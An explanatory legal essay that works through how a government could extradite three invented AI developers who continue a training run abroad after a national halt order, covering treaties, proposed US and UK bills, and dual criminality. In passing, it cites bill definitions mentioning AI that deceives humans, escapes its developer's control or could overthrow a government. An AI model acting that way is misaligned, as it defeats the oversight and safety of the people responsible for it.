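# Extraditing AI developers who defy a national halt order

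## What a halt order is and how extradition works

Extradition is the formal process by which one country hands a person over to another for trial or punishment. A halt order is a binding government order to stop training or developing specified AI systems. If developers ignored the order and continued their work abroad, the government that issued it could ask for their arrest and return. That government would be the requesting state, and the country the developers were in would be the country of refuge, which lawyers also call the requested state. No government is known to have used extradition in this way, but the procedure is old and officials have described it in detail.

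A halt order could cover several activities. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (adjusting a model after its main training), with control over AI chips as the main way to restrict them. A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let existing models keep running.

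The nearest real examples fall short of a halt order. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the same day that the company was removing access for all users. The order was binding, but it concerned the use of finished models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that September, but did so voluntarily. In the same month, Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Another bill, announced on September 3 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*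 (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), would pause advanced AI development and threaten violators with prison.

A developer who wanted to carry on would have reason to consider moving abroad, because a government can send inspectors only to data centers on its own soil. Even a very broad international agreement might leave somewhere to go. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes an agreement signed by China and every NATO member, and still allows for outside states with some capacity to develop frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts countries outside the agreement among the main threats to it. Some governments would welcome the business. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, describes Austria's wish to attract top AI labs after US government action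 disrupted Anthropic, but doubts that stable law can make up for the loss of American computing power. Companies do change their legal home. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) describes one that did so at great expense, though no halt order was involved. The US government may restrict such moves in advance. President Trump is looking to ban US firms from building AI data centers in foreign countries, according to Hale (2026), in *We're going to keep it all in this country*.

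After a company moves its computation abroad, its home government can still fine it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order about a deployed model. But a company that has also moved its money abroad may not pay. Its executives and engineers are more exposed because they travel, many of them have family and property in the country they left, and they would have to serve any prison sentence themselves.

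### Three suspects

Nationality and rank make a large difference in extradition, so three invented suspects will serve as examples. All three work for the same company, based in the requesting state. After the halt order takes effect, they continue a training run at a data center in the country of refuge, where they are living when prosecutors bring charges.

The chief executive is a citizen of the requesting state and decided to carry on. The research director is a citizen of the country of refuge and has come home to lead the run. The engineer comes from a third country and keeps the chips and software working, but chose neither the project nor the place. The engineer's position is ordinary at an AI company. The June directive, for example, expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

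### What extradition can reach

Extradition applies only to natural persons (human beings), not companies. *International Extradition And Related Matters*, a chapter of the US Department of Justice manual that federal prosecutors must follow, defines it as the surrender of "a person found in one country" to another. The requesting state could therefore recover all three suspects and still have no control over the data center, the chips or the half-trained model. It might also receive documents and other evidence. Modern treaties regularly let the country of refuge send these with the suspect, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress.

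Countries normally extradite people under a treaty. The Congressional Research Service compares extradition treaties to contracts. Each country promises to hand over people the other wants for crimes the treaty covers, unless one of the treaty's exceptions applies. The United States has such treaties with more than a hundred countries. Some countries will extradite without a treaty, though most of those want a promise that the requesting country would do the same for them.

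An extradition treaty does not settle the outcome of a particular case. The Home Office's *Extradition process* (2022) states this plainly about the treaty between the United Kingdom and the United States. Every request to Britain must pass the tests in the Extradition Act 2003, whichever country sends it.

### From charge to arrest

In the example used here, the United States asks the United Kingdom to extradite a developer who has taken refuge there. The details differ for other pairs of countries, and members of the European Union use a simplified procedure among themselves, the European Arrest Warrant, which judges handle without ministers.

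An American prosecutor must first charge each suspect with a crime and obtain an arrest warrant, so extradition could not go ahead if defying the halt order carried only civil fines. The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs must then approve every formal request based on federal charges. Prosecutors and agents may not, on their own, ask foreign counterparts such as the British police to make an arrest. The office asks where the suspect is, what citizenship they hold, what they did and what the case will cost. It could therefore approve a request for one of the three suspects and refuse it for another, even though they all worked on the same training run.

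Next, somebody has to find the suspects, which should be easy for a well-known chief executive and may be harder for the engineer. If nobody knows where a suspect is, the prosecutor can ask for a Red Notice, a request that Interpol circulates to police forces to locate and provisionally arrest the suspect.

Full extradition papers take time to prepare, and a suspect who hears about the charge may leave. Most treaties therefore allow provisional arrest, in which the country of refuge arrests the suspect on an urgent request before the papers arrive. The US Department of Justice's Office of International Affairs decides whether the case is urgent enough under the treaty, and the foreign authorities decide whether to order the arrest. The full papers must follow within 30 days to three months, depending on the treaty, or the suspect goes free. When the suspect seems unlikely to flee, the department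 prefers to send the complete request from the start, because haste leads to mistakes.

Provisional arrest could be hard to justify in a halt-order case. The US Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* describes it as a way to prevent flight, but a government facing a live training run would be in a hurry because the run might finish. A research director who goes to the same office every morning, in their own country, is not obviously about to flee. Whether the run itself would count as urgent would depend on the treaty's wording and how the country of refuge interprets it.

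The State Department sends the formal request as a diplomatic note through the US embassy. The note comes with the text of the law in question, certified copies of the charge and the warrant, evidence of the crime and of the suspect's identity, and a sworn statement from the prosecutor explaining the case. The statement is important because the prosecutor will not appear before the foreign court. The US Department of Justice warns that it matters most when the charge rests on a law unique to the United States, such as its racketeering statute. An offense of defying a halt order would be at least as unfamiliar to a British judge. Suspects can also contest a request over clerical errors and inconsistent dates.

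In Britain the request goes first to the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for extradition. *Extradition to category 2 territories*, the part of the 2003 Act that governs American requests, requires the minister to certify a valid request, with limited exceptions. A Home Secretary could not reject the request at this stage just because the halt order seemed foolish. The request then goes to Westminster Magistrates' Court, where a district judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, which represents the requesting state in court, the judge needs reasonable grounds to believe that Britain can extradite for the offense and that the material in the request would justify a warrant in a comparable British case.

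After the arrest, the judge tells the suspect what the request contains, explains that they may consent to surrender, which would avoid most of the remaining steps, sets a hearing date and decides on bail. Bail matters more here than in a typical fraud case because a research director could return to work on the training run unless the bail conditions prohibited it. The United States is stricter about bail when another country requests extradition from it. The government opposes bail, and courts grant it only in "special circumstances". Even if the suspect is held in custody, colleagues can keep the training run going.

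### What the court decides

At an extradition hearing in an American court, the judge decides whether there is probable cause, that is, reasonable ground to believe that the suspect committed an offense within the treaty. The judge does not decide whether the suspect is guilty, and the US Department of State says that the hearing "lacks the formalities of a trial". The government may prove probable cause entirely by hearsay. The suspect may offer evidence that undermines probable cause, but defenses that would excuse the act have to wait for the trial. If the engineer had fled to the United States and said that the company had forced them to keep working, the extradition judge would not rule on that defense.

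British courts ask for even less evidence from some countries. According to Crown Prosecution Service guidance, the United States, Canada, Australia and the parties to the European Convention on Extradition do not have to establish a prima facie case, meaning evidence on which a jury could convict. Lawyers for the three suspects in London would therefore do better to challenge the legal conditions for surrender than the strength of the evidence.

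The judge checks that the papers comply with the Act, that the person in court is the one named in the request, and that the alleged conduct amounts to an extradition offense. The judge must also be satisfied that surrender would respect the suspect's human rights. Extradition can also be barred because the suspect has already faced trial for the same offense, because so much time has passed that surrender would be oppressive, or because the suspect is too ill. The judge must also refuse if the real purpose of the request is to punish the person for their political opinions, race, religion or nationality.

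Forum, one of the British bars to extradition, fits this kind of case unusually well. It applies when a substantial measure of the activity took place in the United Kingdom and the judge decides, based on a fixed list of factors, that extradition would not be in the interests of justice. Our three suspects did much of what the charge describes at a British data center, so they would probably meet the first condition easily, and the argument would be over whether extradition is in the interests of justice.

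### Appeals, the minister and the handover

If the judge finds every condition met, the case goes back to the Home Secretary, who decides whether to surrender the suspect. The Crown Prosecution Service lists three main questions at this stage: whether the suspect could face the death penalty, whether the requesting state will keep to the charges in the request, and whether a third country that earlier sent the suspect to Britain must first agree. If none of these prevents surrender, the Home Secretary must order extradition.

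Both the suspect and the requesting state may appeal to the High Court against the judge's decision or the minister's. They can appeal further to the Supreme Court only with permission and on a point of law of general public importance. A first prosecution for defying a halt order might well raise such a point, because no court would have ruled on one before.

When another country seeks a suspect who is in the United States, a judge certifies that the suspect is extraditable, and the Secretary of State can then choose whether to surrender them. This leaves room for a political decision that the British statute largely removes. The suspect cannot appeal directly against the certificate, but can ask another court for habeas corpus, a limited review of whether the detention is lawful. If that fails, they can appeal. A government that loses before one American judge may bring a new complaint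 before another, and the Congressional Research Service quotes the view that it may do so "apparently endlessly".

If the appeals fail and the minister agrees to the extradition, the requesting state sends officers, usually US Marshals in an American case, to collect the suspect. The chief executive, as a US citizen, would need a valid American travel document. The Justice Department would have to ask the immigration authorities for special permission to let the research director and the engineer into the United States. Treaties often set a deadline for collecting the suspect, and if the requesting state misses it, the country of refuge lets the suspect go.

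The last restriction is the rule of specialty, under which the requesting state may try a surrendered person only for the offenses for which the other country granted surrender. Suppose prosecutors discover after the engineer arrives that the engineer had also helped smuggle chips out of the United States before the halt order. They could add that charge only if Britain consented, or if the engineer had been free to leave for a reasonable time and had stayed.

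## Making defiance of a halt order a crime

Before the United States can ask Britain to extradite the three suspects, an American prosecutor has to charge them with a crime. Neither country has a law that specifically punishes people for defying an order to stop training AI, though several proposals would create one. Extradition requires an offense that is in force when the suspects act, carries a long enough prison term and covers what they do abroad. The prosecutor also needs evidence against each suspect by name. Every current proposal lacks at least one of these things or leaves it in doubt.

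### When the offense takes effect and how serious it must be

The US Constitution bars Congress from punishing an act that was legal when the person did it, and the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. A training run can begin before a ban and end after it takes effect. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for the United Kingdom by the non-profit ControlAI, would make each day of illegal development a new offense. A developer who started a run legally could continue without penalty until the law took effect, but would commit an offense each day from then on. The law would take effect only three months after royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, and some training runs would be over by then. The main American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would pause advanced AI development immediately, according to *Sanders superintelligence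 ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

Extradition treaties leave out minor crimes. The treaty between the United States and the United Kingdom covers conduct that both countries can punish with a year or more in prison, while the one between the United States and Canada requires more than a year. These thresholds apply to the longest sentence the law allows, not the one a suspect is likely to get. An offense with a maximum of exactly one year could therefore support an extradition request to the United Kingdom but not to Canada.

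### Fines, licenses and promises

Extradition treaties set their minimum penalty in prison time, so an offense punishable only by a fine does not qualify, however large the fine. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act contains no prison terms, so it gives a prosecutor no grounds to seek the chief executive's extradition. The daily fines in the AI Kill Switch Act don't provide grounds for extradition either.

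Licenses have a similar weakness. Once the American pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Stan reports. A company that has already left the country may not care about losing its charter. Extradition would be possible only if operating without a charter, or violating its terms, were also a crime punishable by prison.

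AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary, so a company would not commit an offense merely by breaking one.

A rule backed only by fines can still help prosecutors prove a more serious charge. ControlAI's draft would require developers to take precautions against improving certain dangerous skills in their models, such as hacking. Developers who failed to do so would face only a fine. But if that failure was connected to the risk of creating superintelligence, a court could treat it as sufficient proof of recklessness unless other evidence pointed the other way. Recklessly developing superintelligence would carry a maximum sentence of life in prison.

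### The American bill with a 20-year maximum

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on September 23, 2026. Its pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more computing operations, and would last until a new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who try to violate or circumvent the pause or the permanent ban on superintelligence. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports more cautiously that the 20-year maximum would apply in some cases.

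The permanent ban covers more than finished superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits that could lead to it. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason objects that the sponsors describe today's models as having such traits, so the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have.

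The pause would be easier to use in an extradition request than the ban. Investigators can estimate a run's computation from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity bills. To prove a precursor trait, they would need experts to testify about what the model can do, and they may have no access to it while it is in a British data center. Some of the wording is also open to argument. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Reason considers it debatable whether a doubling would count as "greatly" accelerating research.

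The penalty for circumvention could matter a great deal for people who leave. If the chief executive, while still in the United States, has the half-trained model copied to a British server and sends money to rent chips there, prosecutors could charge those acts as an attempt to get around the pause without relying on anything that happened in Britain. The research director, who joined the run in Britain, may have done nothing in the United States at all. In that case, prosecutors could charge the director only if the law applies abroad, and the sponsors' summary includes no rule on that. Its proposals for the rest of the world are international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls.

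Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In an interview released on November 11, which Reason quotes, Casar called for a narrower successor in the new Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI.

Either bill could settle in one sentence whether it covers acts abroad. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders compares the 20-year maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One federal law in that field, which punishes helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear program, has the same maximum and states that the crime applies outside the United States.

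### Punishing acts in another country

Without a sentence in the statute extending it to conduct abroad, prosecutors would start at a disadvantage. American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court relied on this presumption to reject a lawsuit by Australian investors over shares they had bought in Australia.

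An older exception covers crimes against the government itself. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Court allowed the prosecution of Americans accused of plotting at sea and in Brazil to defraud a shipping company that the US government owned. It reasoned that Congress could hardly have meant to protect the government from fraud only at home. Prosecutors could argue that a halt order also protects the government, since the Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence to include systems capable of overthrowing the government. The suspects would reply that they had taken nothing from the government, and that Congress could easily have mentioned foreign data centers if it meant to include them.

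Congress also needs a reason that other countries will accept for punishing acts on their soil. Nationality is the simplest, because a country may regulate its own citizens wherever they live. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines against an American living in Paris who had ignored subpoenas to come home and testify. The chief executive would be in much the same position, as a US citizen abroad defying an order from the US government.

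The research director and the engineer are not American, so prosecutors would have to base jurisdiction on the run's effects or on the danger it posed to the state. Many countries accept, within limits, that a state may punish foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory, and American antitrust law applies this principle. But a foreign price-fixing scheme raises prices for American buyers, while a training run from which nothing has been released may so far have created only a risk.

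The protective principle allows a state to punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten its security or basic government functions, such as counterfeiting its money or forging its passports. It suits a halt order better because it does not require any harm to have happened yet. But the principle is narrow, and the country of refuge would have to agree that an unfinished AI model is that kind of threat. A government that had welcomed the data center probably would not agree. Dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, could raise the same problem from the British side.

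### The British draft

The proposed British law avoids these difficulties by not applying to acts abroad. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support the bill but has left room for narrower measures on national security. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the text, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. That draft dates from May 2026, and the bill Sobel presented may differ from it.

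The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can overcome or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who deliberately or recklessly helps to develop such a system could go to prison for life, which might give another country human-rights grounds to refuse surrender. The same maximum applies to deliberate work on automating AI research.

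ControlAI also proposes giving the Home Secretary two powers that amount to a halt order. An emergency direction could require a developer to stop work when a model's dangerous skills have reached, or are approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no rule. It would last at most six months, and the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal. A suspension notice could also stop work, but only if the Home Secretary reasonably believes that the recipient has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing the work could contribute to superintelligence. Anyone who ignores either one would face up to two years in prison.

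Two years meets the usual treaty minimum, and the charge would be fairly simple to prove. An emergency direction must specify the activities or systems it covers, the reasons for it and how long it lasts. Prosecutors would mainly need to show that the recipient knew about the direction and carried on without a reasonable excuse. For the offense that carries a life sentence, they would need to prove that the suspects either were trying to bring about superintelligence or recklessly took a substantial risk of doing so.

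The draft also contains clerical mistakes that a suspect's lawyers might notice. For example, the section on penalties for ignoring precautions refers to a paragraph about reviewing the rules instead of the one that creates the offense. Parliament could easily correct this before the bill became law.

Section 38 is a much bigger obstacle, because it says that nobody commits an offense solely through activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. If Britain issued an emergency direction and the suspects moved their run to France, neither the two-year offense nor the one that carries a life sentence would apply to the work there. The result might be different if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organizational work stayed in Britain, for example because a London office still assigned the chips and approved each stage.

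The location of the run matters more than that of the executive. A chief executive in Paris who directs a run in Manchester counts as acting in Britain. The draft would therefore let Britain pursue a developer who fled and left the run going at home, but not one who moved the whole run abroad, except for what that person did before leaving. ControlAI describes the domestic ban as a first step toward an international agreement, which may explain why the draft does not cover runs abroad.

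### A bill that covers work abroad but has no prison term for it

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley took the opposite approach in the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321). Part of the bill would forbid any "United States person" to conduct AI research or development in China, or anywhere for Chinese companies, universities or government bodies. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, American companies and the companies they control, so an American lab could not avoid the ban by working through a Chinese subsidiary.

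A legislature could adapt this clause to a halt order by replacing China with any place outside the United States. The clause would then cover the chief executive in Britain, who is an American citizen, but it would cover the research director and the engineer only if they were permanent residents of the United States.

The penalty for breaking the research ban is a problem for extradition because it includes no prison term. An individual would face a fine of up to $1 million and the loss of federal contracts, grants and licenses. The bill does set prison terms for people who import or export AI technology or finance certain Chinese AI companies. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* gives the maximum for importing or exporting AI as 20 years. The bill could therefore support an extradition request for sending a model to China, but not for training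 one there. Hawley introduced it on January 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse in January if it does not pass.

### Court orders and contempt

A court could issue the order instead. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model by showing a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico published the draft on October 16, 2026, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it after safety advocates complained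 that it would make dangerous models harder to stop.

American courts can already imprison people who disobey their orders. Federal law sets no maximum sentence for criminal contempt, so the possible sentence could be long enough to meet the minimum that most extradition treaties require. An injunction also binds a company's officers and employees once they know about it, so it could bind all three suspects if they were within the court's jurisdiction. Contempt would still be an unusual basis for an extradition request, and the suspects would contest it.

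Anthropic's draft is limited in a more basic way as a halt order, because it covers only the release or use of a model. A company that kept its new model inside a British data center might be doing nothing the court could forbid under the draft. The draft would also bar any other agency or official from suspending a model. Depending on the final wording, that could prevent the government from using some of its existing powers.

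### Emergency powers and export controls

The strongest of those powers comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Anyone who willfully violates such an order faces up to 20 years in prison. Orders can cover American citizens wherever they live, and foreign nationals may commit a crime if they cause a violation or conspire in one.

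The law is a poor fit for an American company training a model on its own chips at home, because the threat may not come from abroad and there may be no foreign property involved. It would fit better if the company moved the training run to Britain and rented buildings and equipment from British owners. As a partial precedent, US Treasury rules issued under this law have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI developers since January 2025, partly based on how much computation their models use.

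The president could still lose in court. The law exempts the import and export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. Developers could argue that a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are information too. The Supreme Court has also rejected a new use of the law, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the president could not use it to impose tariffs. A ban on training would be closer to the prohibitions the law is normally used for, but it would still be a new use.

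Export controls address the problem by regulating chips. American law can require a license to ship a controlled chip abroad and to change its use once it is there. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. If the Commerce Department forbade the unlicensed use of these chips for large training runs, a British data center that switched them to such a run could be breaking American law, whatever its staff's nationality. Liability might extend to the research director and the engineer as well as the chief executive.

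This rule also has a gap, because a data center that was already using its chips for the same training run when the order came would not have changed their use. The government can also restrict what Americans do abroad even when no controlled item moves, but only for certain purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence, and these would not include an ordinary commercial training run. Prosecutors could therefore use existing law against some runs, particularly new ones on recently exported chips, but existing law would not reliably enforce a general halt order.

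### Executives and engineers

People who do not run the company can also be guilty. Section 22 of ControlAI's draft treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offense, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, as having committed it too. That would include the engineer, who could escape conviction only by showing that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who had read about the halt order in the news and kept the chips running would have no defense under this section.

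Rank matters more at sentencing. For the offenses of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court must consider how much control the person had, whether they held a senior position, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated with the authorities. Directors count as senior, and so does anyone with a significant role in managing a substantial part of the work. The research director would probably count as senior even without a seat on the board. The engineer might get a much shorter sentence, although the legal maximum would be the same.

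American law similarly punishes a person who intentionally helps someone commit a federal crime as if they had committed it themselves, and conspiracy to commit a federal crime usually carries up to five years in prison. The state of mind that prosecutors must prove depends on the offense. For willful violations of emergency orders or export controls, they generally have to show that the suspect knew the conduct was illegal. That should be easy to prove against a chief executive who received the order personally, but it may be hard to prove against an engineer whom the company's lawyers had assured that moving to Britain made the work legal. The Sanders-Casar bill would make convictions easier because its criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, as Reason points out.

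Congress could go further and punish executives for failing to prevent a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to. The same rule would help prosecutors convict a chief executive who claimed to know nothing about the training run. But the offense in *Park* carried at most a year in prison, and some extradition treaties require a longer maximum sentence. Courts might also be less willing to accept such a rule for a crime that carried 20 years.

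The prosecutor's evidence would differ for each suspect. To help show that the chief executive and the research director controlled the project, the prosecutor could use records of who approved its budget, set its technical goals, assigned its chips and had the power to cancel it. ControlAI lists such decisions as evidence that someone directed the work. The most useful evidence against the engineer would probably be access logs and messages showing that the engineer knew about the order while keeping the system running.

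Engineers may also be the best source of evidence against their superiors. ControlAI's draft would require the government to reduce liability for people who provide important information about someone else's offense before coming under investigation themselves. It would also grant immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. An engineer who reported the run early enough might never face an extradition request.

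## Whether the same act is a crime in the country of refuge

A British judge hearing an American extradition request must decide whether the suspects' acts would also be a crime under British law. This requirement, called dual criminality, is a serious obstacle to extraditing developers who defy a halt order, because hardly any country has made it a crime to train an AI model without permission.

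### Comparing acts or comparing offenses

In *El-Khouri v Government of the United States of America* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described two versions of the rule. Under the offense test, a court breaks the foreign crime into its legal elements and looks for a domestic crime that matches them. Under the conduct test, it considers only whether the suspect's alleged acts would break its own law. Britain's highest court chose the conduct test in *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), partly because matching elements had long complicated and delayed extradition. Most common-law countries also use the conduct test. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Collins v. Loisel* (1922) that the two countries' crimes need not have the same name or scope.

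The choice of test would matter greatly in a halt-order case. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill depends on how many computing operations a training run uses. ControlAI's draft for Britain has no such limit, and its main offenses are developing superintelligence and working to automate AI research. A court that compared the elements of these crimes would find little in common and refuse the request.

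Under the conduct test, prosecutors have a better chance if they write the request with British law in mind. Suppose the chief executive told staff that the new model would design its successors without human help. American prosecutors would not need that fact to prove a breach of the pause, but they should include it because it could bring the same conduct within the British offense of automating AI research. British judges consider the conduct specified in the request and ignore background. A request that gave only the size of the run and the date of the halt order might not describe a British crime.

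### Refusals over sanctions and export controls

US emergency powers and export controls are the existing laws that prosecutors could most easily adapt to a halt order. Extradition requests based on each have failed in Europe on the ground that the act was not a crime in the country of refuge, though diplomacy may have influenced the outcomes.

Italian police arrested Mohammad Abedini, a 38-year-old Iranian engineer, on an American warrant on December 16, 2024. The US Justice Department accused him of supplying Iran with drone technology used in an attack in Jordan that killed three American troops, according to ABC News' *Italy's justice minister seeks to revoke the arrest of an Iranian*. He faced one charge of conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and two charges of supporting, or conspiring to support, a foreign terrorist organization, resulting in deaths.

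On January 12, 2025, the Italian justice minister, Carlo Nordio, asked the Milan appeals court to revoke Abedini's arrest. In a note quoted by LaPresse, the ministry cited Article 2 of the extradition treaty between Italy and the United States, which requires the offense to be punishable in both countries. The ministry found nothing in the Italian criminal code that corresponded to conspiracy to violate the emergency-powers act. It objected to the terrorism charges because the United States had presented no evidence for them. The only fact it considered clearly established was that companies linked to Abedini had made technological tools with possible military uses and traded them with Iran. The court released him, and he flew home the same day.

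A court applying the conduct test might have disagreed about the first charge. In Italy, exporting dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, without a license is punishable by prison. That offense is in a separate statute, so someone who searched only the criminal code would miss it. The ministry also based its view on the file as it stood in January, before any court had ruled on a full extradition request.

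Iran had detained an Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, three days after Abedini's arrest. She returned to Italy on January 8, four days before the minister acted. Tehran denied holding her to put pressure on Italy, according to ANSA's *Nordio asks to revoke Abedini's arrest* (2025). But ABC News reported that Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni credited her release to a "diplomatic triangulation" with Iran and the United States. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Italian judges would interpret the treaty, but better evidence that a government wanting to free a suspect can find a respectable legal reason in dual criminality. A government that wanted to keep a valuable AI company could do the same.

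French police arrested Majid Kakavand, an Iranian engineer, at a Paris airport in March 2009. American prosecutors accused him of buying electronic parts from US companies through a firm in Malaysia and sending them on to Iran, including to military buyers. In May 2010 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to extradite him. The parts did not count as dual-use goods under the European rules France applied, and France had no equivalent to the general American embargo on Iran, so selling them to Iran would not have been a crime in France. Less than two weeks later, Iran let a detained French academic, Clotilde Reiss, go home. France denied that the two cases were connected.

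The *Kakavand* decision depended on a list of controlled goods, and limits on computing power could cause the same difficulty. The Sanders-Casar pause would start at 10^25 operations, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban above 10^24. It estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. If one country adopted the lower limit and its neighbor the higher one, a developer could train a model of that size across the border without committing a crime there, and the neighbor would have grounds to refuse extradition.

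Extradition requests for export-control offences can succeed when both countries restrict the same goods. Britain, which also restricts exports of missile parts, extradited Christopher Tappin, a retired businessman, to Texas in 2012 over a plan to sell missile batteries to Iran. A country of refuge that controls AI chip exports much as the United States does might surrender someone who had smuggled chips, even if it had no law against training AI models.

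### The date that counts

If a country of refuge bans the conduct only after the suspects have arrived, whether the ban helps the requesting state depends on whether the act had to be a crime when it was committed or only when extradition was requested. The House of Lords ruled on this question in 1999, after Spain asked Britain to extradite Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, for torture in Chile. Torture committed abroad had become a crime in Britain only in September 1988. The Lords held that the conduct had to be a British crime when it took place, which removed most of the charges.

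That ruling concerned an earlier extradition statute, but in *Norris* the Lords also looked to the date of the conduct under the current Act. The United States wanted Ian Norris, a British executive, for fixing prices in the 1990s. Britain had since made price fixing a crime, but the Lords held that price fixing alone had not been a crime at the time.

Britain therefore could not help the United States by passing a law after the training run had finished. If ControlAI's draft took effect halfway through the run, an extradition request could cover only the remaining days. An engineer who resigned the day before it took effect would have committed no offense under the new law.

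### Acts outside the requesting state

The suspects in the example did most of their work in Britain, so the United States would be punishing acts outside its territory. Many countries will extradite in that situation only if they would punish the same kind of act committed outside their own territory. Section 137 of the Extradition Act 2003 sets this requirement in Britain.

Section 137 sets different tests depending on where the suspect acted. For conduct in the requesting state, the judge decides whether the same conduct in Britain would be a crime with a maximum sentence of at least a year. For conduct outside the requesting state, the judge has to swap Britain and the requesting state in the facts, leaving anything that happened in a third country where it was. The judge then decides whether a British court could try the suspect on those reversed facts.

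Joseph El-Khouri, a British and Lebanese national living in the United Kingdom, won his case on this point. American prosecutors charged him with seventeen offenses related to insider dealing. They alleged that he bought confidential information about mergers that analysts at banks' London offices had leaked, and used it to bet on the share prices of six American companies. He allegedly made nearly $2 million, trading through a British broker. His only alleged act in the United States was paying for a middleman's hotel room in New York.

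The lower courts accepted the American argument that El-Khouri's conduct had occurred in the United States because it had probably affected American markets. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that only the place where he physically acted counted and that the hotel bill was incidental. The court therefore considered whether he would have committed a crime under British law if the countries were swapped and he had traded in the United States through an American broker. British insider-dealing law requires the trader, the broker or the regulated market to be in the United Kingdom, and on the swapped facts none of them was. The court ordered his release in February 2025, although both sides agreed that what he had allegedly done in London would be a crime there.

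The reasoning is that Britain should allow other countries as much jurisdiction as it claims for itself, "but no more". Clifford Chance's *UK Supreme Court narrows test for extradition* (2025) predicts that the judgment will limit foreign requests, most often American ones, over acts in Britain that have an impact overseas. A training run in a British data center closely fits that description if it alarms the US government.

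Britain's treaty with the United States lets the government of the country of refuge grant extradition at its discretion even when that country's law would not punish such an act committed abroad. But the 2003 Act requires the judge to release the suspect if the conduct is not an extradition offense, so the case would never return to the Home Secretary for that decision.

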